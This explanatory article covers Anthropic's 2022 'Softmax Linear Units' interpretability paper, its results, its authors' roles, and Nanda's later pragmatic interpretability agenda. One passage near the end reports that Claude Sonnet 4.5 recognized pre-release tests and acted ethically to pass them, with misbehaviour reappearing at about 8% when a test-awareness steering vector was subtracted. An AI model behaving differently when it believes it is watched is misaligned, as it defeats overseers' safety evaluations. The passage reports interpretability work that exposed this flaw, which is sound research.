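# The "Softmax Linear Units" paper (2022) and its authors

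## Why language-model neurons were hard to interpret in 2022

The AI company Anthropic published *Softmax Linear Units*, by Elhage, Hume and 31 colleagues, on its Transformer Circuits site on 27 June 2022. *Softmax Linear Units* proposed replacing a language model's activation function with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU, so that more of the model's neurons would respond to something a person can name.

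The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts and steps that people can understand. Developers choose a language model's architecture and training data, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does, and nobody writes down what those numbers mean. Researchers in this field try to work that out, partly in the hope of checking models for dangerous behaviour by looking inside them.

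### Inside an MLP layer

Language models predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most are transformers, networks that keep a long list of numbers (a vector) for each token and update it in a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information from one token to another, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each token position separately. Both layers add their results to the token's vector, which Anthropic's researchers call the residual stream.

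Suppose a model has reached the last word of "the boat drifted towards the river bank", and that its vector for "bank" has 1,000 numbers. Attention layers have already brought in some information from "river". The MLP layer now does the following:

1. An operation called LayerNorm shifts and rescales the vector, so that its numbers have a mean of zero and a fixed overall size.
2. A matrix of learned weights turns the 1,000 numbers into 4,000, one for each neuron in the layer.
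3. The activation function turns each neuron's input into its output, a single number called its activation.
4. A second matrix turns the 4,000 activations back into 1,000 numbers, and the layer adds these to the vector for "bank".

If one of those neurons responded to land beside water, its activation would be high here and low for "bank" in a sentence about loans. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues noted in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that the fourfold widening is typical.

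In the notation of *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), slightly simplified, a neuron computes y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the w's are its weights, b is a constant and f is the activation function. In 2022, f was commonly GeLU, the Gaussian error linear unit. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) gives a close approximation, x * sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An input of 3 gives roughly 3, an input of 1 gives about 0.84, and an input of −3 gives almost 0. The layer is useful because of this bend, without which its two matrices would collapse into a single multiplication.

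LayerNorm discards a vector's overall scale, so doubling every number in the vector doesn't change the result.

### Why study single neurons

Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program and its activations to the program's variables. A weight between two neurons is hard to understand without knowing what the neurons represent, just as a line of code is hard to understand without knowing what its variables hold. Activations are also the more promising place to start because there are far fewer of them than parameters.

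A space of 4,000 dimensions is too large to inspect region by region, because volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The researchers therefore try to split the activations into features, properties of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is base64 code" (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). "Feature" is hard to define exactly. In a follow-up, *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this was slightly circular.

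They also assumed that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors a model first uses to represent its tokens. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". But a space has infinitely many directions, so researchers need a way to choose which ones to examine.

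Nothing makes the individual coordinates of the residual stream special. Every layer reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would change the value of every coordinate without changing the model's behavior.

The activation function removes this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. Consider a layer with two neurons that uses ReLU instead of GeLU to keep the arithmetic easy. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so inputs of (1, −1) become (1, 0). If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The two results differ, so the choice of axes matters. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes, here the neurons, a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes it plausible, but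 not certain, that features will line up with neurons.

In vision models, individual neurons often correspond to recognizable features. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found neurons that detect curves at particular orientations. They gave seven kinds of evidence for this. When they generated images to excite one of these neurons as much as possible, they got curves. When they gradually rotated an image of a curve, one detector stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their theory of how it worked, and largely reproduced the original's behaviour.

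### Neurons with several meanings

InceptionV1 also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues concluded that it responds to three separate things rather than a subtle visual theme they share, because the images that excite it show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately. Elhage and colleagues, who describe the same kind of neuron as responding to cat heads, car fronts and paws, were a little more cautious. They thought it more likely that the network had grouped unrelated things together, but they could not entirely rule out that paws and cars have something deep in common, or that some baffling neurons track real features that people have yet to recognise.

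A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated features, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. A 2017 article, quoted in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), had already concluded that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding neural nets".

Polysemantic neurons make a computation hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between concepts, which no one can examine individually.

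The problem appeared to be worse in language models than in vision models. Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that the neurons they examined in a small language model each fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum. The essay also cites a 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that individual neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons.

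### The superposition hypothesis

Even with a privileged basis, features can fail to line up with neurons. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detected only cars. In the next layer, the car feature was spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. This is hard to explain as a failure to tell cars from dogs, because the network had already separated them. Olah and colleagues proposed that the network mixes the two to save a neuron, since cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place and later layers can usually recover which one was present.

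According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has neurons because each feature is a direction that runs across many neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, they cause interference, in which one active feature looks like faint traces of others.

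*Toy Models of Superposition* describes tiny networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

Suppose the five directions are labelled A to E in order around the pentagon, and a later layer tests for a feature by measuring how far the vector points in that feature's direction. If only A is active, with strength 1, the test for A gives 1, the tests for its neighbours B and E give 0.31, and those for C and D give −0.81. An activation function can remove the false signals by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting anything negative to zero, which leaves A at 0.69.

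When A and C are active together, their readings drop to 0.19 each, while B, which lies between them, has a reading of 0.62. The same filtering then leaves only B, even though B was not in the input.

The scheme works as long as features rarely occur together, so the hypothesis depends on features being sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. If two independent features each occur on one token in a thousand, they occur together on one in a million. Many features of text are much rarer than one in a thousand. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with a modest public presence, including themselves. Language models have information about several of the authors, who presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

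On this account, a neuron is polysemantic because its axis does not line up with the direction of a single feature. The architecture fixes the axes and training fixes the feature directions, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the two need not match. The activation function still favours alignment, and an especially important feature may get its own neuron, but the benefit of representing more features can outweigh that pressure.

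Under superposition, no choice of axes can give every feature its own axis, because there are more features than axes. And if superposition lets a model represent more than it otherwise could, removing it should make the model worse at predicting text.

In June 2022 there was little direct evidence for superposition. Elhage and colleagues admitted that researchers often treated it as the default explanation simply because it seemed more compelling than the alternatives. Three months later, in the toy-models paper, they wrote that they knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration of it in a neural network. They demonstrated it in tiny networks with artificial data, and thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still listed superposition under "core hypotheses".

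### How far Anthropic had got

*Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread, a series of articles on vision models that Chris Olah and colleagues began at OpenAI in 2020. Its central idea was that weights connect features into circuits, small subnetworks whose algorithm a person can read. A car detector, for instance, responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Olah later brought the approach to Anthropic, where the team turned to language models.

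Elhage and colleagues began with simpler models. The transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, from December 2021, had at most two layers and left out MLP layers, which were the hard part to interpret. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, had 96 layers and alternated attention with MLPs. Leaving out the MLPs made the models easier to analyze because an attention layer, apart from the step that determines which tokens to attend to, consists entirely of matrix multiplications. Elhage and colleagues could multiply the matrices together to get tables that link input tokens directly to output tokens, without having to interpret the activations in between.

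This led them to induction heads. An induction head is a part of an attention layer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction heads raise the probability of "sat".

Multiplying weight matrices together doesn't work for an MLP layer, because GeLU is applied between its two matrices. Elhage and colleagues called their lack of success with MLP layers "a major weakness of our work". MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads interact with them, so without understanding MLP layers, researchers could hope to understand less than the remaining third.

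The team had expected MLP neurons to be easier to interpret. These neurons have a privileged basis, there are four times as many of them as residual stream dimensions, and information can bypass them, all of which should reduce polysemanticity. But the team struggled to form even a hypothesis about most neurons. The exception was a band about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

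The next paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (March 2022), worked around the problem. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues asked whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text. They followed 34 transformers through training and disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times to measure the effect. Induction heads formed early, during the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning suddenly improved. The team could show a causal link in small attention-only models, but for large models with MLP layers they had mainly correlations, which some other change at the same point in training might explain. They also could not identify induction heads from the weights of the large models, as they had in the small ones, so they defined them by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens.

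By June, the group had a fairly detailed account of models that aren't used in practice, but only indirect evidence about those that are. To go further, it needed to find out what MLP activations represent, and it had learned almost nothing about the first MLP layer in particular "despite significant effort".

### Two ways to deal with superposition

If superposition was the cause, there were broadly two remedies, and *Zoom In* had mentioned both in 2020. Researchers could train models with less superposition, or they could untangle an ordinary model's features after training. The second approach, which later became dictionary learning, avoids the first's risk of reducing the model's performance.

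Elhage and colleagues chose the first route anyway. They said their intuition was that avoiding superposition during training would be easier than dealing with it afterward. They described the difficulties more fully in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Untangling a large model after training would mean taking the activations of millions of neurons over billions of tokens and splitting them into perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons, without knowing the right number in advance. Training already pushes against superposition to some degree, because interference between features makes predictions worse, but that pressure is gone once training ends.

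Unlike most reverse engineers, Anthropic's researchers could change the system they were studying. Anthropic designed its own models, and the activation function was a relatively simple part to change.

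## How the SoLU activation works, and what the tests found

### From GeLU to SoLU

GeLU multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that input. In the exact version, this number is the probability that a random draw from a standard normal distribution falls below the input. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* loosely describes this as scaling an input by how much greater it is than other inputs. Those other inputs are hypothetical draws from the distribution, not the inputs to other neurons in the layer.

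SoLU replaces the hypothetical inputs with the real ones. The starting point is the approximation x * sigmoid(1.7x), because the sigmoid is a special case of softmax. Softmax raises e to the power of each number in a list and divides each result by the total, which gives positive shares that sum to one. If the list contains only x and 0, the share of x is eˣ / (eˣ + 1), which is exactly sigmoid(x). Elhage and colleagues dropped the factor of 1.7 and extended the list to all the neurons in the layer:

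SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x)

Here x is the list of all the neurons' inputs, and the function multiplies each input by that neuron's share. For a layer with four neurons, the results compare with GeLU's as follows.

| Inputs | GeLU | SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4, 0.84, 4, 0.84) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.84, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

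In the first row, the large values suppress the small ones. The large and small inputs differ by a factor of 4, but their SoLU outputs differ by a factor of 80. Barez and colleagues compare this to lateral inhibition in the brain, where an active nerve cell dampens its neighbours.

The other two rows matter more for superposition. A feature that lines up with one neuron keeps 95% of its size, while a feature spread evenly over all four keeps a quarter. In a layer of 4,000 neurons, an evenly spread feature would keep 1/4,000. This creates pressure during training to give a feature its own neuron, since the feature then reaches the next layer at a useful strength.

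An example with only four neurons understates how strongly SoLU shrinks its inputs. In a layer of 4,000 neurons where all the other inputs are zero, an input of 4 gets a softmax share of only about 1%, and an input must reach about 8.3 to get half.

### The cost, and the extra LayerNorm

In preliminary experiments, models that used SoLU alone had neurons that seemed much easier to interpret, but the models were worse at predicting text. They performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues point out that the superposition hypothesis predicts this kind of drop.

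The researchers then added a second LayerNorm directly after SoLU. This eliminated the loss in performance, and the neurons still looked more interpretable. They had hoped the extra LayerNorm would correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, but they later concluded that at least part of the improvement probably came from the return of superposition.

The algebra shows how this could happen. Written out for neuron i, SoLU gives xᵢ * exp(xᵢ) / S, where S is the sum of exp(x) over all the neurons. S is the same for every neuron in the layer, and LayerNorm ignores any factor that all the numbers share, so S drops out:

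LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x * exp(x))

Dividing by S makes spread-out features small. With the extra LayerNorm, however, that division changes only the activations between SoLU and the LayerNorm, which Elhage and colleagues examined, and has no effect on what the rest of the model receives. A model trained with x * exp(x) in place of SoLU would compute the same outputs.

A feature spread over two neurons might have inputs (1, 1, 0, 0). SoLU shrinks this to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), a vector of length 0.52. For the single-neuron input (4, 0, 0, 0), the output has a length of 3.8, about seven times as long. LayerNorm then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives (1, 1, −1, −1) and about (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). (This example ignores the learned multiplier and offset that LayerNorm usually applies to each neuron.) Both results have a length of 2, so the spread-out feature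 leaves the layer as strong as the single-neuron feature.

The exponential still has an effect, however. SoLU turns the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) into values that differ by a factor of 80 before LayerNorm, so the combined function still favours features that produce a large value on a single neuron. This may be why the neurons stayed easier to interpret after LayerNorm was added.

Elhage and colleagues called the recovery in performance the first real, "albeit circumstantial", evidence for preferring superposition to other explanations of polysemantic neurons. It's circumstantial because the recovery could also have come from the extra LayerNorm making the model easier to train, as they originally intended.

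### Performance against ordinary models

All the main results come from models with both SoLU and the extra LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues argued that companies would be reluctant to adopt an interpretable design that performed worse, because training the largest models already cost millions of dollars and making up for the worse performance would cost millions more.

The researchers trained pairs of models at a range of sizes, from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), with each size roughly four times the one before. The two models in a pair differed only in the activation function. To compare them, the researchers converted differences in prediction error into differences in model size. If a SoLU model with 1 billion parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary model with 2 billion, it would score 2.

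Every SoLU model scored between 0.95 and 1.05, and the largest scored 1.01. Elhage and colleagues thought differences this small were probably noise. They also ran seven standard tests of skills such as answering questions and completing passages. SoLU models did better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but there was no consistent pattern overall. The ordinary models may have had a slight advantage, because the team used settings that had worked for ordinary models and did not tune them for SoLU.

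SoLU slowed training by less than 1%. In the larger models, the neurons of a layer were divided among several processors, and comparing all of them would have required extra communication. The team therefore applied softmax and LayerNorm separately to the neurons on each processor, so each neuron was compared only with others in its group. In informal experiments, this made little difference to performance or interpretability.

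### The blinded test

Proving what a neuron responds to can take months, so Elhage and colleagues instead measured whether a person could quickly find a plausible explanation. An evaluator saw about 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, that contained tokens on which the neuron fired strongly. Shades of red showed how strongly it fired on each token. After one to two minutes, the evaluator marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

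The test covered models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. At each size, the evaluators judged 60 randomly chosen neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary one. They also judged 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, which brought the total to 660. The evaluators were authors on the paper and had an interest in the outcome, but they did not know which model a neuron came from.

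| Model | Ordinary | SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

Samples of 60 are small, so some of these differences could be due to which neurons the evaluators happened to see. The standard error of a difference between two percentages is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of neurons. Pooling the four smaller sizes gives 240 neurons of each kind and a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. The 25-point gap is almost six times that, far too large to be chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 34 points.

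At 64 layers, the gap is 9 points, with a standard error of 8.8. The 95% interval runs from about −8 to 26 points, so the data are compatible with no benefit or with one as large as in the smaller models. Elhage and colleagues describe a sharp transition at around 50 billion parameters, but 120 neurons are too few to establish this. The SoLU models' rate did fall from about 60% to 42%, a drop of about 2.5 standard errors.

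They offered two possible reasons for the weaker result. The neurons of a larger model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise, and their impression from browsing the 64-layer model was that its neurons did. SoLU may also have less effect in deep models for some reason related to how they train. If the first reason fully explained the result, one might expect the ordinary model's neurons to become harder to interpret too, but the share that could be interpreted hardly changed.

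The model with only the extra LayerNorm scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, which suggests that LayerNorm provided part of the benefit. With 60 neurons, though, its score is only about 1.4 standard errors from either of the other two.

These calculations account only for the choice of neurons, but the evaluators also differed. All three rated about 60% of the SoLU neurons as interpretable, but one rated about 20% of the ordinary neurons as interpretable, while the other two rated about 40%. When they compared notes afterwards, the first evaluator seemed to have been stricter, especially in being less willing to ignore weak firings. All three still found SoLU neurons easier to interpret. The models also shared one basic architecture and one dataset, so the result might not carry over to others.

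A larger problem is that the snippets showed where a neuron fired but rarely where it failed to fire. If every strong firing fell on a phrase about music, the evaluator would mark the neuron as interpretable, even if the neuron responded to something narrower and did not fire on most phrases about music. The evaluator saw such counterexamples only when they happened to occur in the same snippet as a strong firing.

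### What the neurons responded to

Elhage and colleagues also explored the SoLU models more freely. They started with the one-layer model because it allows a second check on each interpretation. An MLP neuron there can affect the prediction only directly, so, leaving LayerNorm aside, multiplying its output weights by the matrix that produces the token scores shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely.

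One neuron fired on base64 text. Its weights raised the probability of jumbled mixed-case strings, which are typical of base64, and lowered that of common English words. These two separate pieces of evidence agree, and together they give a readable rule that if the current text is base64, more base64 is likely to follow. Other neurons responded to text in capital letters, or to a number followed by a comma, such as the "4," in "4,096".

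For comparison, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined a one-layer model with ReLU activations. The neuron in that model that best matched base64 also fired on code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

In the larger models, neurons at different depths seemed to do different jobs:

- **Early layers** joined tokens into meaningful units. One neuron fired on the "ing" of "Trending", which the model receives as the two tokens "Trend" and "ing". Others separated different uses of the same token. Three neurons responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, and none of the three fired on the English word.
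- **Middle layers** contained more abstract features. One neuron fired on numbers, whether written as digits or words, only when they counted people. Another seemed to help the model read the columns of tables laid out in plain text.
- **Late layers** turned words back into tokens. A neuron in the last layer fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps the model to write "stragglers" as "st", "rag", "glers". Another fired on "n" and promoted "app", on the way to "nappies".

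The early neurons were the biggest advance, since the team had made almost no progress with the first MLP layer of ordinary models. Many of these neurons fit the pattern "token X in language Y", so researchers might be able to study them as a family instead of one at a time. Some neurons in small models also appeared to split in larger ones. For example, a neuron for hexadecimal text (numbers written with the digits 0–9 and the letters A–F) was replaced by separate neurons for particular characters, such as "3" in hexadecimal.

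This part of the work was exploratory. Elhage and colleagues did not search systematically or run the same exploration on ordinary models, although they said they had been unable to find most of these things before SoLU. They were not highly confident in most of their interpretations. They also cited a warning from Bolukbasi and colleagues that neurons can look interpretable only because researchers focus on the strongest examples from a narrow set of texts.

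### Features in the small activations

If the extra LayerNorm lets superposition back in, a SoLU layer should contain two kinds of features. Some would line up with individual neurons and dominate whenever they are present. The rest would be spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when none of the first kind is active.

In the four-neuron layer, a feature spread over the last two neurons, with inputs (0, 0, 1, 1), comes out of LayerNorm at full strength, as (−1, −1, 1, 1). If a feature on the first neuron is also active, the inputs become (4, 0, 1, 1) and the output is about (1.73, −0.60, −0.57, −0.57). That is almost the same as the output for (4, 0, 0, 0), so the spread-out feature has nearly disappeared.

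Elhage and colleagues looked for the second tier in real models by collecting examples on which neurons fired at many different strengths and comparing the activations before and after the extra LayerNorm. After the LayerNorm, neurons that had seemed interpretable fired on many more unrelated examples, especially among their weak activations.

One author then looked more closely at a single neuron that responded to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they described parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among the weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it, as the two-tier account predicts. The author was not blinded and the study covered only one neuron, but Elhage and colleagues thought the effect was striking enough to be real. In *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the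 “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) found no compelling evidence of hidden features in a one-layer SoLU model, but they did the work quickly at a hackathon and had not checked it carefully.

Elhage and colleagues called SoLU "a double-edged sword" for this reason. It makes some features much easier to study, but may make the rest harder to study than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm could miss those features entirely and believe they understood the whole layer. The authors still thought SoLU was an improvement, because they understood many more features than before.

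Hidden features also weaken the blinded test, because its evaluators saw only strong activations, taken from before the extra LayerNorm. In a note added to the paper later, the authors wrote that they had become "more pessimistic about this metric". They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when it activated strongly would usually have one meaning in general. Further experiments made them doubt this, at least for models designed to have clean strong activations, such as those using SoLU. They concluded that the metric was probably a poor guide for building models with monosemantic neurons. When Bricken and colleagues scored neurons and features in 2023, they drew examples from each of 11 equal intervals between zero and the strongest activation.

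## What each author did, and where they work now

*Softmax Linear Units* has 33 authors, but six of them did almost all of the research and writing. Elhage and colleagues set out who did what in a statement at the end of the paper:

| Task | People |
|---|---|
| Implementing and training the SoLU models | Nelson Elhage |
| Building tools for viewing neurons | Elhage, with contributions from Tristan Hume, Catherine Olsson and Chris Olah |
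| Quantitative test of the neurons | Elhage, Hume and Dario Amodei |
| Open-ended exploration of the neurons | Olah most extensively; also Elhage, Olsson, Neel Nanda and Hume |
| Drafting the paper | Amodei and Olah, with significant contributions from Elhage, Hume, Olsson and Nanda |
| Managing the project | Olah and Amodei |
| Running the computing cluster | Nova DasSarma and Eli Tran-Johnson |
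| Leading the work on shared training infrastructure | Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Nicholas Joseph and Jared Kaplan |
| Core contributors to that infrastructure | Tom Henighan, Scott Johnston, Sheer El Showk, Joseph and Ben Mann |
| Advice throughout | Kaplan, Jack Clark, Brown and McCandlish |

### Who led the research

Elhage, listed first, ahead of Hume, largely led the work. Elhage trained the models, built most of the tools, took part in the test and the exploration, and helped write the paper. The author list marks Elhage as a core contributor to research and infrastructure.

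Hume worked on the test, the exploration, the tools and the text. Elhage and Hume also looked for more rigorous ways to describe neurons, such as comparing them to regular expressions. A regular expression is a pattern that matches text of a certain form, such as a number followed by a comma. A computer can check whether a neuron fires exactly where the pattern matches, on far more text than a person could read. This includes text where the neuron should not fire, which the evaluators in the published test seldom saw.

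Olah and Amodei managed the project and wrote the first draft, and Elhage did most of the technical work, so "led by Elhage and Hume" is an incomplete description. The ideas came out of conversations between Olah, Elhage, Olsson, Nanda and Hume. Olah was also the contact for questions about the paper.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had an unusually hands-on role. He was one of three people who carried out the quantitative test, which had three evaluators, so he presumably judged neurons himself. Judging 660 neurons at one to two minutes each takes 11 to 22 hours.

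### Why there are 33 names

Training a model with 50 billion parameters takes a lot of shared software, even though changing its activation function takes only a few lines of code. At two bytes per parameter, such a model takes up about 100 gigabytes, more than a typical AI chip could hold in 2022, so the software has to divide the model among many chips and coordinate their work. The SoLU team also needed ordinary models for comparison.

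Most of Anthropic's technical staff had helped develop this infrastructure and the machine learning behind it, and the company credited them as authors. The statement names 17 of the 33 individually. Six did the research and writing, eight led or were core contributors to the infrastructure, two ran the cluster, and Clark gave advice. The other 16 appear only in the author list, though the statement also credits "other members of Anthropic" with miscellaneous help during the writing. The length of the list is therefore a poor guide to how many people at Anthropic worked on interpretability in 2022.

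### The co-founders

Seven of the eight people usually listed as Anthropic's co-founders are authors: Dario Amodei, Brown, Clark, Kaplan, Mann, McCandlish and Olah. The eighth is Daniela Amodei, the company's president, whom the authors thank in the acknowledgements.

Anthropic now counts seven co-founders, leaving out Mann. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public, refers to the two Amodeis and "our five other co-founders". Dina reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026) that a footnote says Mann has been part of the company since its founding in January 2021 and is "often referred to as a co-founder", but that the filing's other references to co-founders do not include him. A spokesperson said it was still fair to call him one. CBS News also counted seven in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders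 are worth about $20 billion each* (2026), its report on the share sale on 19 November.

By the company's count, six of its seven co-founders are authors. They are the last six names in the author list, where machine-learning papers often put senior researchers, and Mann is tenth.

According to the filing, the seven co-founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and Mann has no say in how they use it. However, a separate trust can elect a majority of the board.

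### Current roles

Elhage and Hume still work at Anthropic, but both have left interpretability. Elhage has moved to the pretraining team, which handles the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Hume runs a performance optimization team, according to an undated personal website.

Elhage and Hume both had backgrounds in software engineering rather than AI research. Elhage had worked on a system for updating the core of the Linux operating system without restarting the computer, and had built a regular-expression search engine for large bodies of code. At the trading firm Jane Street, Hume had designed a tool that shows every function a program calls in the moments before a chosen event. This experience was useful because the project needed large training runs and new tools for examining the trained models.

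All the co-founders among the authors hold senior positions at Anthropic. On the day of the filing, Lichtenberg (2026) reported the roles of six of them in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, and Dina reported Mann's role two days later.

| Author | Role in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive |
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute |
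| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer |
| Ben Mann | Co-leader of Anthropic Labs, the company's experimental arm |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect |
| Chris Olah | Leader of interpretability research |

Nanda had left Anthropic by the time the paper came out, but he did the work while he was there, according to a note beside his name. In July 2025 he was running the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, lists the same role in its undated profile *Neel Nanda*. He has supervised about 50 of the programme's alumni.

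### Olah at the Vatican

On 25 May 2026, Olah spoke at the presentation of *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. Anthropic published the speech as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026).

Olah told the audience that people understand an airplane because they designed every part of it, whereas AI models "are grown" on a structure loosely modelled on the brain. *Softmax Linear Units* had drawn on the same distinction. Its authors changed the structure, hoping to get more readable neurons.

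Olah's comparisons had changed, however. In 2022, he and his co-authors described their goal as turning networks into understandable computer programs. At the Vatican, he compared making a model to bringing a fictional character to life, and said that his team had found structures that mirror results from human neuroscience. Some of this change may be due to the audience.

He also said that the team had found evidence of introspection, and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". A state could functionally mirror fear, for example by making a model more likely to avoid something, without the model feeling anything. Olah said he did not know what the findings meant, but argued that they deserved continued attention. The speech did not describe the experiments behind them. He also argued that questions about the character of AI models were partly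 for religion, philosophy and the humanities.

Above all, he asked for critics outside the industry. He said that every leading AI company, including Anthropic, is under commercial and geopolitical pressure, and that its staff are also subject to pride and ambition. He thought these incentives would influence even people who sincerely meant to do the right thing. The concern also applies to interpretability, since a company that studies its own models has a stake in the results.

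### Nanda's case for pragmatic interpretability

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues wrote that even if people could label every neuron in a large model, they would still need some way to organize or summarize the labels to form an overall picture. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million MLP neurons, so at one to two minutes each, one person would need roughly 40 to 80 working years just to label them.

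Nanda has moved away from the goal of complete reverse-engineering, and according to MATS he has been more pessimistic about it since mid-2024. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, said in summary that Nanda hopes researchers could, 90% of the time, pick up 90% of the concepts a model is using, and that this would be useful if combined with other safety techniques.

In December 2025, Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped pursuing a complete account of how networks work. Instead, they would choose problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, turns out well, favouring those that suited their skills.

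Their main example came from Anthropic. When the company tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. A team led by Jack Lindsey then subtracted a steering vector from the model's activations. A steering vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept, in this case being tested. With the vector subtracted, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

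The researchers exposed a serious flaw in a safety test without understanding most of the model. The 8% figure is less certain than the flaw itself. Subtracting the vector only partly solved the problem, so the true rate could be higher, and the subtraction might also have changed the model's behaviour in other ways.

Nanda's team recommended that researchers measure their progress with proxy tasks, and Nanda also presented this idea in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. A proxy task stands in for a larger goal that researchers can't yet test, and has an objective result that they can check now. To decide whether a task is suitable, they should ask whether success at it would convince them that they had come closer to the larger goal.

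The team drew this lesson partly from its own mistakes. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that split another model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and then reconstruct the activations from those features. The team judged its designs by how accurate the reconstruction was for a given number of active features. The designs improved on this measure, but the team could not say what an improvement meant. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable.

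The team learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few of these features would perform better than others on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. Results were also poor on unlearning, or removing particular knowledge from a model. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things the researchers had not expected.

The blinded SoLU test had a similar problem. The researchers later lost confidence in their measure, and they had no separate task on which better understanding should have improved the results.

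In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team argued that more of the researchers who shared its goals should take the pragmatic approach. The team did not call for an end to ambitious work. It accepted that complete reverse-engineering might succeed with more time and investment, and that exploratory research driven by curiosity could produce important insights.

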